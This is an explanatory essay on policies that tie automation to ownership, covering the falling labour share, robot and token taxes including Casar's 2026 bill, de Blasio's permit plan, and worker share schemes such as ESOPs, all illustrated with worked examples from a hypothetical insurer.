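# Tying automation to ownership: robot taxes, worker shares, public wealth funds and data dividends

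## What it means to make automation depend on ownership

Some policy proposals would let a firm replace people with machines only if it pays to do so, while others would require that workers, citizens or the people whose data trained the machines own part of those machines. Automation here means using any machine or software, from a welding arm to a chatbot, to do tasks people used to do for pay. An ownership condition is a rule that lets a firm automate, or automate on better terms, only if a named group owns or receives part of the gain.

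Most of these ideas predate current AI, but layoffs have made them more urgent. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 by the same point in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The 2026 cuts made up 21% of all announced cuts. The count relies on the reasons employers gave, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales.

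A hypothetical insurer employs 400 people at $60,000 each, so its annual wage bill is $24 million. After its other costs it has $40 million a year to divide between staff and owners, which leaves the owners $16 million. It then licenses software for $3 million a year and dismisses 200 claims handlers. (Senator Sanders's office names Salesforce and Artisan among firms that advertise "digital labor" as a way to stop hiring people.) The wage bill falls to $12 million and the owners' income rises to $25 million. The owners gain $9 million a year and the software company gains $3 million, while the 200 claims handlers lose $12 million in pay. Managers, who answer to a board that shareholders elect, made the decision without giving the claims handlers a say.

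In practice, competition may force the insurer to pass some of its gain to customers, and many of the handlers will find other work, perhaps at lower pay.

### The labour share

Before the change, the insurer's staff received 60 cents of every dollar divided between staff and owners, and afterwards they received about 32 cents. For a whole country, this fraction is called the labour share. It is the part of national income that people receive for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital. The usual American figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, is slightly narrower. It is the compensation of labour divided by the value of output in that sector.

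When a machine can do a person's work, its price caps the wage, so income moves towards the machine's owner. If software can do a claims handler's job for $15,000 a year, an employer has little reason to pay a person $60,000 to do it. The Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman, in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014), calls it an "iron law" that the better machines substitute for a skill, the more they press down on the pay of people who sell it.

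Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that new technology raises the pay of whichever input is harder to expand. Investors can build more machines, while the number of workers grows slowly, so the gains should go to wages. Freeman accepts that the long record fits this, since the return on capital has stayed roughly constant while real wages have climbed, but he objects that Simon treated all workers as alike and ignored who owned the machines. Advanced AI raises a further difficulty, because Simon's result needs labour to stay scarce. Once software can do the whole of a job, every new copy adds to the supply of that kind of work. Comparative advantage, the principle that people can still find work where the machines' lead over them is smallest, may keep people employed, but it does not guarantee any minimum level of pay.

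Workers' share of income in the United States has fallen, which is the trend that worries Freeman. It ranged from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It fell again the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Freeman found that the share also fell between 1990 and 2009 in 26 of 30 countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies.

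These numbers don't show how much of the fall is due to machines. Most of the American decline came before modern AI, and GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions and the move of factory work to cheaper countries, with automation and potentially AI contributing more recently. Freeman writes that the size of the fall also depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed and the public sector.

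A fall in labour's share of income would matter less if the people who lost wages also owned stock, but most do not. The richest tenth of households own 84% of American-held shares, according to a summary of the Accountable Capitalism Act from Senator Warren's office, and more than half of households own none.

### Income rights and control rights

Owning part of a company usually brings both income rights and control rights. Income rights entitle the owner to dividends and to the sale value of the asset. Control rights let the owner decide how the company uses the asset, through votes, board seats or vetoes. A person can hold either kind of right without the other, and proposals that sound alike often differ in which rights they grant.

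Retirement savers are the most common case of income without control. One of the dismissed claims handlers may own a small share of the insurer through a pension plan and so collect a few dollars from the dismissal, but an asset manager casts the vote. *Corporate Accountability and Democracy*, a plan from Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, claimed that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard together would be the largest shareholder in 438 of the S&P 500 companies, and that fewer than 50 people at the three firms decided how to vote. Treating three competitors as a single bloc probably overstates their unity, but the figure still fairly illustrates how removed savers are from the decision.

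Elizabeth Warren's rival plan offered workers control without income. Employees of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue would elect 40% of the board but receive no shares, according to KVIA's *Bernie Sanders wants to give workers an ownership stakes in big companies*, a CNN report. Sanders wanted workers to have both control and income. Large companies would issue new stock to worker-run funds, at least 2% a year until the funds held 20%, and employees would elect 45% of directors. At the minimum pace, the funds would take ten years to reach 20%, and workers would still hold a minority of shares and board seats. Their income rights would also be incomplete. The shares would carry dividends and votes, but nobody could sell them, as The Week's *Bernie Sanders finally embraces socialism* explained.

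### Freeman's thesis

The case that ownership matters more than the technology itself usually starts with Freeman's argument. He holds that whatever machines become able to do, and however fast they improve, their effect on people's well-being depends chiefly on who owns them. In his thought experiment, a robot can do your job exactly as well as you and earn what you earn. If you own the robot, you keep your income and gain free time. If someone else owns the same robot, that person collects your former pay while you look for worse work.

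Freeman concludes that workers must draw a substantial part of their income from capital. Unions could in principle win them a share of the gains, and governments could tax owners and redistribute the money, but in 2014 he expected little from either because he saw unions weakening and public budgets under strain. Without wider ownership, he foresaw a new "economic feudalism" in which a few billionaires dominate both markets and governments. He would accept many routes to wider ownership, including pension funds and mutual funds, but prefers employee ownership, in which workers hold a stake in the firm that employs them.

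The thought experiment is persuasive about income, but it assumes that each worker has a very large stake: ownership of an entire replacement. If the insurer's 400 original employees instead jointly owned 20% of it, the Sanders figure, and it paid out all its profit, they would receive $5 million a year after the software arrives. That is $12,500 each, against a lost wage of $60,000. People who never worked for the insurer would get nothing. The experiment also starts after somebody has built the robot and put it to work, so it does not show whether different owners would have made the same choice.

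### From a permit to a fund

Proposals differ in how much they make a firm's decision to automate depend on others. The table shows how six kinds of condition would apply to the insurer, from strongest to weakest.

| Condition | What the insurer must do | What the dismissed handlers get |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Obtain an agency's approval before it cuts jobs | The terms the agency sets, such as a new job or severance |
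| Consent by workers | Reach an agreement with its staff first | Whatever they can bargain for, including a refusal |
| Compulsory share transfer | Issue shares to its workers | Dividends, and votes if the shares carry them |
| Tax per machine | Pay the tax | Nothing directly; the state receives the money |
| Tax break for shared ownership | Nothing, though it pays less tax if staff hold shares | Shares, if the insurer chose to offer them |
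| Fund unconnected to the firm's decision | Nothing | The same payment as any other citizen |

Only a permit or a consent rule can block the insurer's automation outright. In practice, though, a heavy tax may deter more automation than a permit that an agency grants to everyone who applies.

Outright bans would go above the top row of the table, but they leave no gains from automation to share, so they don't raise the question of ownership. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes new laws that forbid administrators to replace California State University faculty with AI and require public school employees to be human. An older survey by Vivian Dong, then a law student at Harvard, reports that an Indian minister promised to keep out self-driving cars to protect drivers' jobs, and that a New York transport lobby asked for a 50-year ban on them.

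Consent has mostly come through union agreements, including those of dockworkers. Taxes come in several designs. A robot tax falls on machines that replace workers, while Congressman Greg Casar would tax AI providers, at higher rates for use by big corporations. Tax breaks have the longest record, as the United States has given them for employee stock ownership plans since 1974. Freeman estimates that firms with these plans employ about 11 million people. Firms get the tax break whether or not they automate. At the bottom of the table, the economist Noah Smith has suggested giving citizens a portfolio of shares in companies that rely heavily on automation, and Sanders's 2026 bill would use a public fund.

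Almost no proposal requires firms to share ownership before they may automate. The closest is a lesser-known clause of the 2019 Sanders plan. Most of that plan applied to large companies whether they automated or not, but this clause would have required firms that replaced workers with machines, or moved their jobs abroad, to share the gains with those workers. According to HuffPost, firms that automated jobs would have had to give the affected workers shares. Workers would have received these shares because the firm had automated, but they would have had no power to block the decision beforehand.

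### De Blasio's permit plan

Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, made the proposal closest to a permit during a short run for president. His campaign called for a Federal Automation and Worker Protection Agency (de Blasio campaign, 2019). A company planning to adopt technology that would cause substantial job losses would have to report the jobs and hours it expected to cut, notify the workers, and wait for approval.

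To win approval, the company would have had to either give each affected worker another job with equivalent pay and benefits, or enrol them in a federal programme that would place them in fields such as green energy, health care and early childhood education, and pay them severance of two weeks for each year of service. For each worker not given an equivalent job, the company would also have owed the equivalent of five years of that worker's payroll taxes, up front. The campaign called this charge a robot tax. De Blasio would also have ended accelerated depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment from taxable profit sooner than the equipment wears out. The campaign expected that change alone to raise $700 billion over a decade.

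The insurer can afford these charges. US payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare take 15.3% of pay, half from the employer and half from the worker, and the plan did not specify whether the charge covered one half or both. On a $60,000 salary, five years of these taxes come to about $23,000 for one half or $46,000 for both. A worker with ten years of service would also get 20 weeks' severance, about $23,000. For 200 people, the insurer would pay a total of $9.2 million to $13.8 million once, while the software earns its owners an extra $9 million every year, enough to cover the charges in 12 to 18 months. Charges of this size might stop a marginal investment in costly machinery, but they would do little to stop cheap software that replaces a whole job.

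The plan also gave workers no shares and no vote on the application, and its published terms listed no grounds for the agency to refuse a company that met them. It would have worked more like a compulsory redundancy settlement than a veto. The plan never came close to being enacted. According to City & State's *De Blasio wants feds to tackle automation* (2020), the idea had gained little traction beyond the *Wired* article in which de Blasio introduced it.

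### Where the proposals part

Supporters of wider ownership disagree about whether it would change what firms do or only who gets the money. Suppose again that the insurer's staff held 20% of it and kept their stakes after dismissal. Their dividends would rise from $8,000 to $12,500 each a year. The 200 who stay would gain $4,500 a year and might well vote for the software, but the 200 who leave would be $55,500 a year worse off until they found other work. A public fund with the same 20% would collect an extra $1.8 million a year and lose no wages. These owners would have different reasons to vote for or against the software, and the holders of the other 80% could outvote any of them.

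People also disagree about who deserves the stake. Employees can point to the jobs they lose, citizens to the public research and institutions behind the technology, and writers or programmers to the work that trained it. Recipients may sell their shares in a bad year, which would return ownership to the people who had it before. Banning sales would prevent this but make the shares less valuable. Some economists would leave ownership as it is and tax the gains, whoever receives them. The hardest disagreement is about political power. Workers such as claims handlers can strike, and a government that taxes their wages has a reason to want them employed. People who live on dividends have no work to withhold, and it is unclear what would oblige a company or a state to keep paying them.

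## Robot taxes and token taxes

A robot tax raises the cost of replacing a person but doesn't change who owns the machine, so its supporters don't have to settle who deserves shares. They argue that firms automate too much because the tax code favours machines and firms ignore what dismissed workers lose. A tax may also be easier to enact than a permit or a share transfer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that firms already know how to file taxes and governments know how to audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax bills by simple majority, while other laws often need a supermajority.

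### The case for charging the machine

Suppose a worker costs an employer $62,000 a year, of which about $57,600 is pay and $4,400 is the employer's half of payroll tax, and a machine can do the same job for $60,000. Without the tax, and with pay unchanged, the worker would be cheaper than the machine. Bill Gates criticized this incentive when he called for taxes on robots and AI tokens, saying the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

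The employer's sums also leave out the worker's loss. The machine saves the firm $2,000 a year. If the worker's next job pays $45,000, the worker loses $12,600 a year, and the firm has no reason to count it. (Falk and Tsoukalas, whom Faivre and Cen cite, add the sales that other firms lose when dismissed workers spend less.)

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. They estimate that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, then to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall. They calculate that the best rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital, with labour taxed less because flaws in the job market already keep employment too low.

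The two sets of rates make the difference in cost look larger than it is, because the labour rate applies to the whole wage while the capital rate applies only to the investor's return after wear and tear. If $10,000 of the machine's $60,000 annual cost is return to investors, raising the tax on that return from 5% to 30% adds about $3,600, or 6%, to the annual cost, which is still enough to save this particular job.

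In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. For the last tasks worth automating, the two cost nearly the same, so automating them saves almost nothing but still puts people out of work. They call this "so-so automation". A government that stops firms from automating those tasks gives up little output and keeps jobs that workers value.

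If Congress left other taxes as they were, the best automation tax in the model would be 10.15%. Firms would then automate a task only if a machine cut its cost by more than 10.15%. The machine in the example cuts costs by 3.2%, so the firm would keep the worker. Employment would rise by 1.14% and the labour share by 1.93 percentage points.

An automation tax is narrower than a tax on capital. It applies only to machines used in tasks that people do relatively well, and not to better machines in tasks that firms have rightly automated already. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a 12.9% automation tax works better if the general tax on capital also falls from 10% to 8.39%. A government that could set labour and capital taxes at their best rates would not need an automation tax. Those rates would raise employment by 4.02%, but the welfare gain would equal only 0.38% of consumption.

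Critics dispute that recent automation has achieved so little. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, criticized an MIT report that made a similar case, and warned that heavier taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Using the example of self-checkout machines, the Tax Foundation objected that the theory omits the useful work shop staff can do once they leave the till. The strength of this objection depends on whether other jobs pay about as well or $12,600 less. Neither side's argument carries over easily to advanced AI, because the theory of so-so automation is about machines that are barely cheaper than people, and software may be 90% cheaper.

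### Write-offs since 2025

Congress has since widened the advantage. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and software in the year they buy it. Under the old law, the share they could deduct in the first year had dropped to 40% in 2025 and would have reached zero in 2027.

The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much of the return on a new investment goes to taxes. For corporations, the new law cut the rate on equipment from 10.8% to 3.3% and on packaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. Research spending already had a negative rate, meaning a subsidy, which grew from 28.5% to 47.2%.

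An immediate write-off lowers the effective tax rate because the government shares the cost of an investment as well as the return. With a corporate tax of 21%, a $100,000 purchase reduces this year's tax bill by $21,000, and the government later takes 21% of what the purchase earns. The tax saving and the later tax roughly cancel out, and if the company borrows the money, it also deducts the interest, which can push the effective rate below zero.

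The new write-offs probably have a modest effect on behaviour. The Congressional Research Service expects them to lower the cost of business capital by 2.3% and raise investment by 1.4%. The write-offs matter less to a company that rents its AI. The insurer from the previous section pays a yearly licence fee, which it could always deduct in full, as it does wages. Its tax saving comes from payroll tax, while the write-offs go to the companies that buy the chips and servers.

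### How large a tax the models support

Economists usually presume that machines should not be taxed. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should not distort firms' choice of inputs, because doing so reduces total output. Having enough other taxes is a demanding condition, since the government would have to be able to tax different kinds of worker at different rates even when they earn the same income.

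Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only what people earn, not which job they do or how many hours they work. If it offers generous support to everyone on a routine worker's income, better-paid people can cut their hours, earn that income and collect the support too.

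A robot tax makes this trick less attractive because it narrows the pay gap, so a non-routine worker would have to work longer to earn as much as a routine worker. The government can then give routine workers more, but it has to weigh that benefit against the output lost when firms use fewer robots.

The tax fades out because people in the model choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. The tax helps older workers who are already in routine jobs. Young people can still choose non-routine work, and the government wants them to, so it promises future routine workers less. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the decade from 2038. It is zero once the older generation retires. The same economists estimate that the actual rate after the 2017 reform was 1.8%.

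Governments may find this plan hard to keep, because each new government would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of its own day. The model also doesn't support Gates's original reason for a robot tax, to replace lost revenue, because automation in the model raises both output and total tax receipts.

Similar models also give low rates. Rebelo and colleagues describe work by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2018), who allow for a continuous range of workers. Their formulas for the best tax use only a few measured quantities instead of a full model of the economy. With empirical estimates, the formulas give small, positive robot taxes, and under some conditions the rate falls as automation advances. Uwe Thuemmel splits non-routine work into cognitive and manual jobs and finds a best rate of at most 1%.

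AI may change which workers need help, since it competes most directly with office work. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore divides people into cognitive and manual workers. In the model, the government at first wants to move income from cognitive workers to manual ones. AI helps by raising manual pay relative to cognitive pay, so the best policy is to subsidise it.

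The best policy reverses once AI has pushed cognitive pay so low that office workers consider switching to manual jobs. It becomes a tax on AI and a subsidy for traditional machinery, because the government now wants to support office workers and more AI would widen the gap it is trying to close. A basic income would not change these results. The paper gives no rates and no date, but it suggests that governments should watch the relative pay of office and manual workers as well as AI's test scores.

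In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) find that the best robot tax is zero under present conditions. In their model, they raise the productivity of automation by 50%, let the economy settle, and then vary one tax at a time. A low robot tax pays for larger transfers to unskilled workers, but it also discourages investment, and everyone else loses more from this than unskilled workers gain. Even if the productivity of automation rises by 200%, the best rate is only 1.0%.

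The robot tax rate rises towards 10% when robots become very close substitutes for unskilled workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. Nakatani and Miyamoto use 1.9 for the present and test values up to 20. Models like this can be fragile. Nakatani and Miyamoto favoured a lower consumption tax in an April draft and a higher one by July, though they kept the zero rate for robots.

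Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Rebelo and colleagues count the losses of people already in routine jobs, while Nakatani and Miyamoto compare the economy before and after it has adjusted. Both arrive at a long-run rate of zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a rate above 10% because they start from taxes they think Congress has set badly and a job market that employs too few people. The redistribution models leave out the shortfall in employment.

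None of these results settles whether to tax AI that can do almost every job. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the best robot tax eventually falls to zero, but this depends on young people having non-routine work to train for. If AI took that work too, the reason for ending the tax would disappear. Nakatani and Miyamoto's experiment with close substitutes also supports a tax, although the best rate still stays below 10%.

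### A small tax and cheap software

A 5% tax on the machine in the earlier example raises its cost to $63,000, so the firm keeps its $62,000 worker. Any rate above 3.3% would have the same effect. But if software can do the job for $5,000 a year, a 5% tax raises its cost to only $5,250, and the worker still loses the job. The rate would have to exceed 1,140% to save that job.

The tax also raises money only when it fails to protect the worker, because a firm that keeps its worker pays no robot tax. If the firm buys the software instead, it pays $250, while the government loses about $8,800 in payroll taxes from the employer and the worker together.

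A tax of about 176% would replace that revenue, and the software would still cost less than $14,000. A government could fund itself with a heavy tax on cheap AI even though the tax no longer saved jobs. But the tax would also prevent useful work that nobody was doing before, such as checking every small claim for errors, which may be worth $10,000 a year to the insurer but not $14,000.

Falling prices make the problem worse each year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the price of the $5,000 software would fall to about $385 in a year, and a 5% tax would then raise about $19.

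### What counts as a robot

To apply a robot tax, a tax office has to decide which machines to tax. Rebelo and colleagues define a robot as any input that replaces routine workers and complements non-routine ones. That definition works in a model, but an inspector cannot tell from an invoice whether a purchase meets it. The same claims software could help an insurer's 400 employees work faster or let it dismiss 200 of them. The automation tax in Acemoglu and colleagues' model requires even more information, since officials would need to know which tasks people do relatively well.

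Taxing AI brings its own difficulties. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity that powers a search engine counts as AI use, since search results indirectly produce data that companies use to train models. Lawmakers would also have to choose whether to tax a model's developer, the company that deploys it or the owner of the data centre.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, rate a levy on firms that dismiss people as hard to audit, although it looks simpler. A firm can avoid the charge by waiting for staff to leave and not replacing them. A new insurer that ran on software from its first day would owe nothing because it would have nobody to dismiss.

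South Korea avoided having to define a robot by using a category already in its tax code. It cut a tax credit for investment in automation. Commentators often call this the world's first robot tax, although it reduced a subsidy and placed no new charge on robots. If a government cut such a credit by two percentage points, a firm buying a $300,000 machine would pay $6,000 more in tax. Faivre and Cen cite an evaluation suggesting that the Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. This finding is encouraging for taxes on equipment that firms buy and list in their accounts, but much less relevant to software that they rent by the month.

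### Measuring and avoiding a token tax

A government can levy a token tax without deciding whether a machine replaced a worker. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process, and providers already count them to bill customers. Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a provider would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it bills. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue.

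Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. A business, such as an insurer that bought claims software, would pay nothing. The tax might raise revenue from the public's use of chatbots, but it would do little to slow the replacement of office workers.

A token tax set as a percentage of the bill is essentially a sales tax on AI, and the number of tokens hardly affects it. A fixed charge per token, which the investor Mark Cuban has proposed, depends entirely on the number of tokens, and the company paying the tax has a lot of control over that number. The count for a given sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A company that redesigned its tokenizer to use half as many tokens would halve its tax without changing its service.

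A fixed charge would also go out of date quickly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Dave Friedman's argument that token prices have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, so any fixed rate would soon be either trivial or confiscatory. Even at Epoch AI's slower rate of decline, a $250 charge on the $5,000 software would equal 65% of its price after one year and more than eight times its price after two, provided the job still took the same number of tokens.

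A token tax is also hard to audit because only the provider can see everything a model generates. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to check the reported token count. It would first test the count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model itself. The plan is weaker when the AI company owns the data centre, because it would have to check itself. Irwin and colleagues list models that firms run on their own machines as an unsolved problem, since those firms buy no tokens.

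Companies could avoid a percentage tax on AI services by shifting the price onto other services. For example, a provider might charge $1 for the AI and $4,999 for consulting. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) warns that owners could manipulate the price of AI services more easily than the rental price of physical capital.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objects that a domestic tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive to customers and that enforcing it would invite surveillance. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* adds that an owner could route licence fees through a low-tax country. It proposes taxing the value that arises in the customer's country, with rules on the prices that related companies charge each other.

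A token tax may also work only for a time. Growiec and colleagues expect it to reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general tax on capital would, because so few people own AI. If software later becomes abundant while chips and robots stay scarce, income would go to the owners of the hardware. AI software's share of national income would shrink towards zero, and the tax would raise almost nothing.

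### Casar's bill

Congressman Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which he introduced with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on August 6, ties an AI tax to the unemployment rate. In May he had suggested measuring computing power as well as tokens, to stop companies from manipulating the token count. Under the bill, AI companies would instead calculate their tax on both the value of the tokens they sell and their revenue from AI, and pay the higher amount, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

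The bill's tax rates start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue, and rise once U-4, a broad measure of unemployment, passes 5%, according to a summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. U-4 includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The bill would value tokens at a fair market price, so a company could not avoid the tax by setting its own price low. It would also tax revenue from some deals with related companies.

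All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration. It would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in fields such as child care and housing, with up to 20% available for training. Displaced workers would have a clearer promise of help than under most robot taxes, but no right to one of the jobs.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. This would extend the tax to open-weight models, but it brings back the problem of proving that software replaced a worker.

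The starting rates are low for what Casar wants them to do. His office says the tax would help cancel the tax break that companies get when they automate a job. If the insurer's software provider passed on the whole 3% tax on the $3 million licence, the insurer would pay $90,000, but it saved about $918,000 in employer payroll tax by dismissing 200 people. The rate would have to be about 31% to match that saving. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its token use. At that rate, the tax on the insurer's licence would recover only about a third of its payroll tax saving.

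The jobs programme would be harder to fund, because the $90,000 would cover only one and a half of the lost salaries. To pay for all 200, the government would need $12 million a year, four times what the insurer spends on the software. Higher unemployment would raise the tax rate, but a tax on AI sales can't easily capture the largest gain in this example, the extra $9 million that goes to the insurer's owners.

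Linking the tax to unemployment would spare Congress from having to predict what AI will do. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if AI replaces few workers, and will raise money for the response if it replaces millions. But unemployment is an imprecise trigger. If a banking crisis raised unemployment, the tax on AI would rise even if nobody had lost a job to AI. A claims handler who moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one would not count as unemployed, so the pay cut would not affect the rate.

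## Giving workers shares in the firms that automate

A tax on AI sales misses the extra profit that goes to the firm using the software. If workers own shares in that firm, they receive part of that profit, and no official has to decide what counts as a robot. The main academic supporters of this approach are Freeman and the Rutgers University researchers Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse. The three wrote *The Citizen's Share* together.

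Supporters argue that workers who own part of the machines have less reason to resist them. Kruse (2016), in *Does employee ownership improve performance?*, reports that firms with employee ownership also tend to perform slightly better. Jack Moriarty, who runs the Lafayette Square Institute, asks in an essay for American Compass whether the Luddites would have smashed textile machines that belonged to them. He cites a 2024 study in which factories with broad employee ownership were more likely to adopt robots.

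The idea goes back to Louis Kelso, the lawyer who invented the American employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP. Kelso expected technology to displace wages and wanted workers to have a "second income" from capital. Most workers had no savings to invest, so under his plan a trust would borrow money to buy shares for them, and the company would repay the loan from its earnings.

How much workers gain depends on the size of the stake and on who gets it. Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $50,000 each and replaces 40 of them with machines that cost $20,000 a year per job. The firm saves $30,000 per job, or $1.2 million a year. If the original 100 workers share a 20% stake and the firm pays out all the savings to its shareholders, each worker receives $2,400 a year. The 60 who stay get this on top of their wages, while for the 40 who were replaced it makes up less than 5% of their lost pay.

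If the same 20% of the gain went only to the 40 dismissed workers, each would receive $6,000. If they received the whole gain, each would get $30,000, but the firm's other owners would have no reason to buy the machines. If they received half, each would get $15,000 a year and the other owners would keep $600,000. A dismissed worker who found a new job at $35,000 would then be no worse off.

### How an employee stock ownership plan works

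Rutgers' *Types of Employee Ownership* (2026) defines an American ESOP as a retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's own stock. Such plans already existed when Congress first recognised them in a 1974 pension law, and Congress added a tax credit for them in 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs)* (2003). The National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO) counts more than 6,400 companies with ESOPs and 15 million participants in 2026, including former employees who have not yet received all their money. But Moriarty puts the number of workers with significant stakes at private companies at about 3 million.

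Suppose the 100-person firm is worth $10 million and its owner wants to sell 20% of it. The company sets up a trust, which needs $2 million to buy the shares. Usually the company borrows the money from a bank or from the seller and lends it to the trust, according to NCEO's *How does a leveraged ESOP work?* The company then pays cash into the trust each year, and the trust uses it to repay the loan. The company can deduct these payments from its taxable income, and the workers pay nothing.

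As the trust repays the loan, it moves shares into individual workers' accounts. It would allocate $200,000 of shares a year for ten years, or $2,000 a year for each worker if the share price didn't change and everyone earned the same salary. Many plans allocate shares in proportion to pay, so a manager on $150,000 would receive three times as much as a machine operator on $50,000.

Workers' shares vest, or become permanently theirs, based on how long they have worked for the company. Under one common schedule, all the shares vest at once after three years. Under another, they vest gradually over six years. When workers leave, the company must buy back their vested shares at fair market value. Because a private company's shares have no stock market price, an independent appraiser sets that value each year.

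An ESOP therefore pays out mostly as a lump sum or instalments after someone leaves, rather than as regular income. If the machines add $1.2 million to annual profit and the appraiser values the firm at ten times its profit, its value rises by $12 million. A fully allocated 20% stake would gain $2.4 million, or $24,000 for each of the 100 workers. This is about six months' pay, and workers may not receive it until they retire.

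### Other ways to share

Cooperatives, trusts and profit-sharing schemes treat people who leave very differently.

| Arrangement | How workers join | What they receive | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOP | The company pays for their shares | The value of their accounts | The company buys back their vested shares |
| Worker cooperative | They buy a membership share | Part of the profit, and a vote | They usually get their capital back |
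| Employee ownership trust | They join automatically | Usually a yearly bonus | Nothing more |
| Profit-sharing | The employer or the law includes them | A bonus that depends on profit | Nothing more |
| Labour's 2018 plan | The law makes the company issue shares to a fund | Dividends up to a cap | Nothing more |

In many cooperatives, members buy and sell their shares at a fixed price, so a member who leaves after the cooperative installs profitable machines gets back the original stake but no part of the machines' future earnings. The evidence on pay is mixed. Kruse reports that cooperatives pay more than conventional firms in Uruguay but less in Italy.

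An employee ownership trust keeps its shares permanently. NCEO gives the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer with 80,000 employees, as the best-known example. The trust never has to buy back shares from departing workers, which puts less strain on the company's cash. But a worker who loses a job to a machine also loses any claim to the profits from that machine.

Profit-sharing gives workers income without ownership. A government can require it without forcing companies to issue shares. France took this approach in the 1960s under Charles de Gaulle.

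The British Labour Party proposed a compulsory share scheme in September 2018. Companies with more than 250 employees would have transferred at least 1% of their shares each year to a fund for their workers, until the fund held 10%. Each worker would have received up to £500 a year in dividends, and the state would have kept the rest. If the 100-person firm were large enough to qualify and its profits were in pounds, a 10% stake would yield £1,200 per worker from automation alone. The worker would keep £500 and the state would take £700, so the scheme was partly a tax on profits. Labour could not introduce it because the party lost the 2019 election.

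### Making ownership a condition

Under existing US tax breaks, an owner who sells at least 30% of a private company to an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) can defer capital gains tax, potentially forever. If an ESOP owns all of an S corporation, a type of company whose profits are taxed to its shareholders, the business pays no federal income tax. These rules reward owners for sharing ownership with workers, but companies that don't do so can still claim the ordinary tax write-offs for machines.

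Kruse lists a stricter option, in which Congress would give corporate tax incentives only to firms with at least a minimal employee ownership programme. American pension and health insurance plans offer a precedent, since they qualify for tax deductions only if they cover a broad range of employees. Governments could also favour firms with broad ownership when awarding contracts, as Freeman suggested in *Who owns the robots rules the world*.

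A condition of this kind works only if the tax break is worth more to the firm than the shares. Suppose the 40 machines cost $100,000 each and last five years. An immediate write-off cuts the firm's tax by $840,000 in the first year. Spreading the deduction over five years would save the same total, but at an interest rate of 8%, getting the money sooner is worth about $116,000. A 20% stake would cost the other owners $240,000 of the gain every year, so they would give up the faster write-off and keep their shares. Even losing the whole deduction would cost them $840,000, less than the $1.2 million cost of the stake over the machines' life. Congress could probably get companies to offer small stakes this way, but not large ones.

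In ImpactAlpha's interview *Joseph Blasi*, Blasi argues that companies dominating AI and its infrastructure should have to offer shares to all their employees in order to use the energy system and the internet. The condition would be hard to refuse because no AI company can do without electricity. But Blasi sets no minimum stake in the interview, so a company might comply by giving each employee a few shares.

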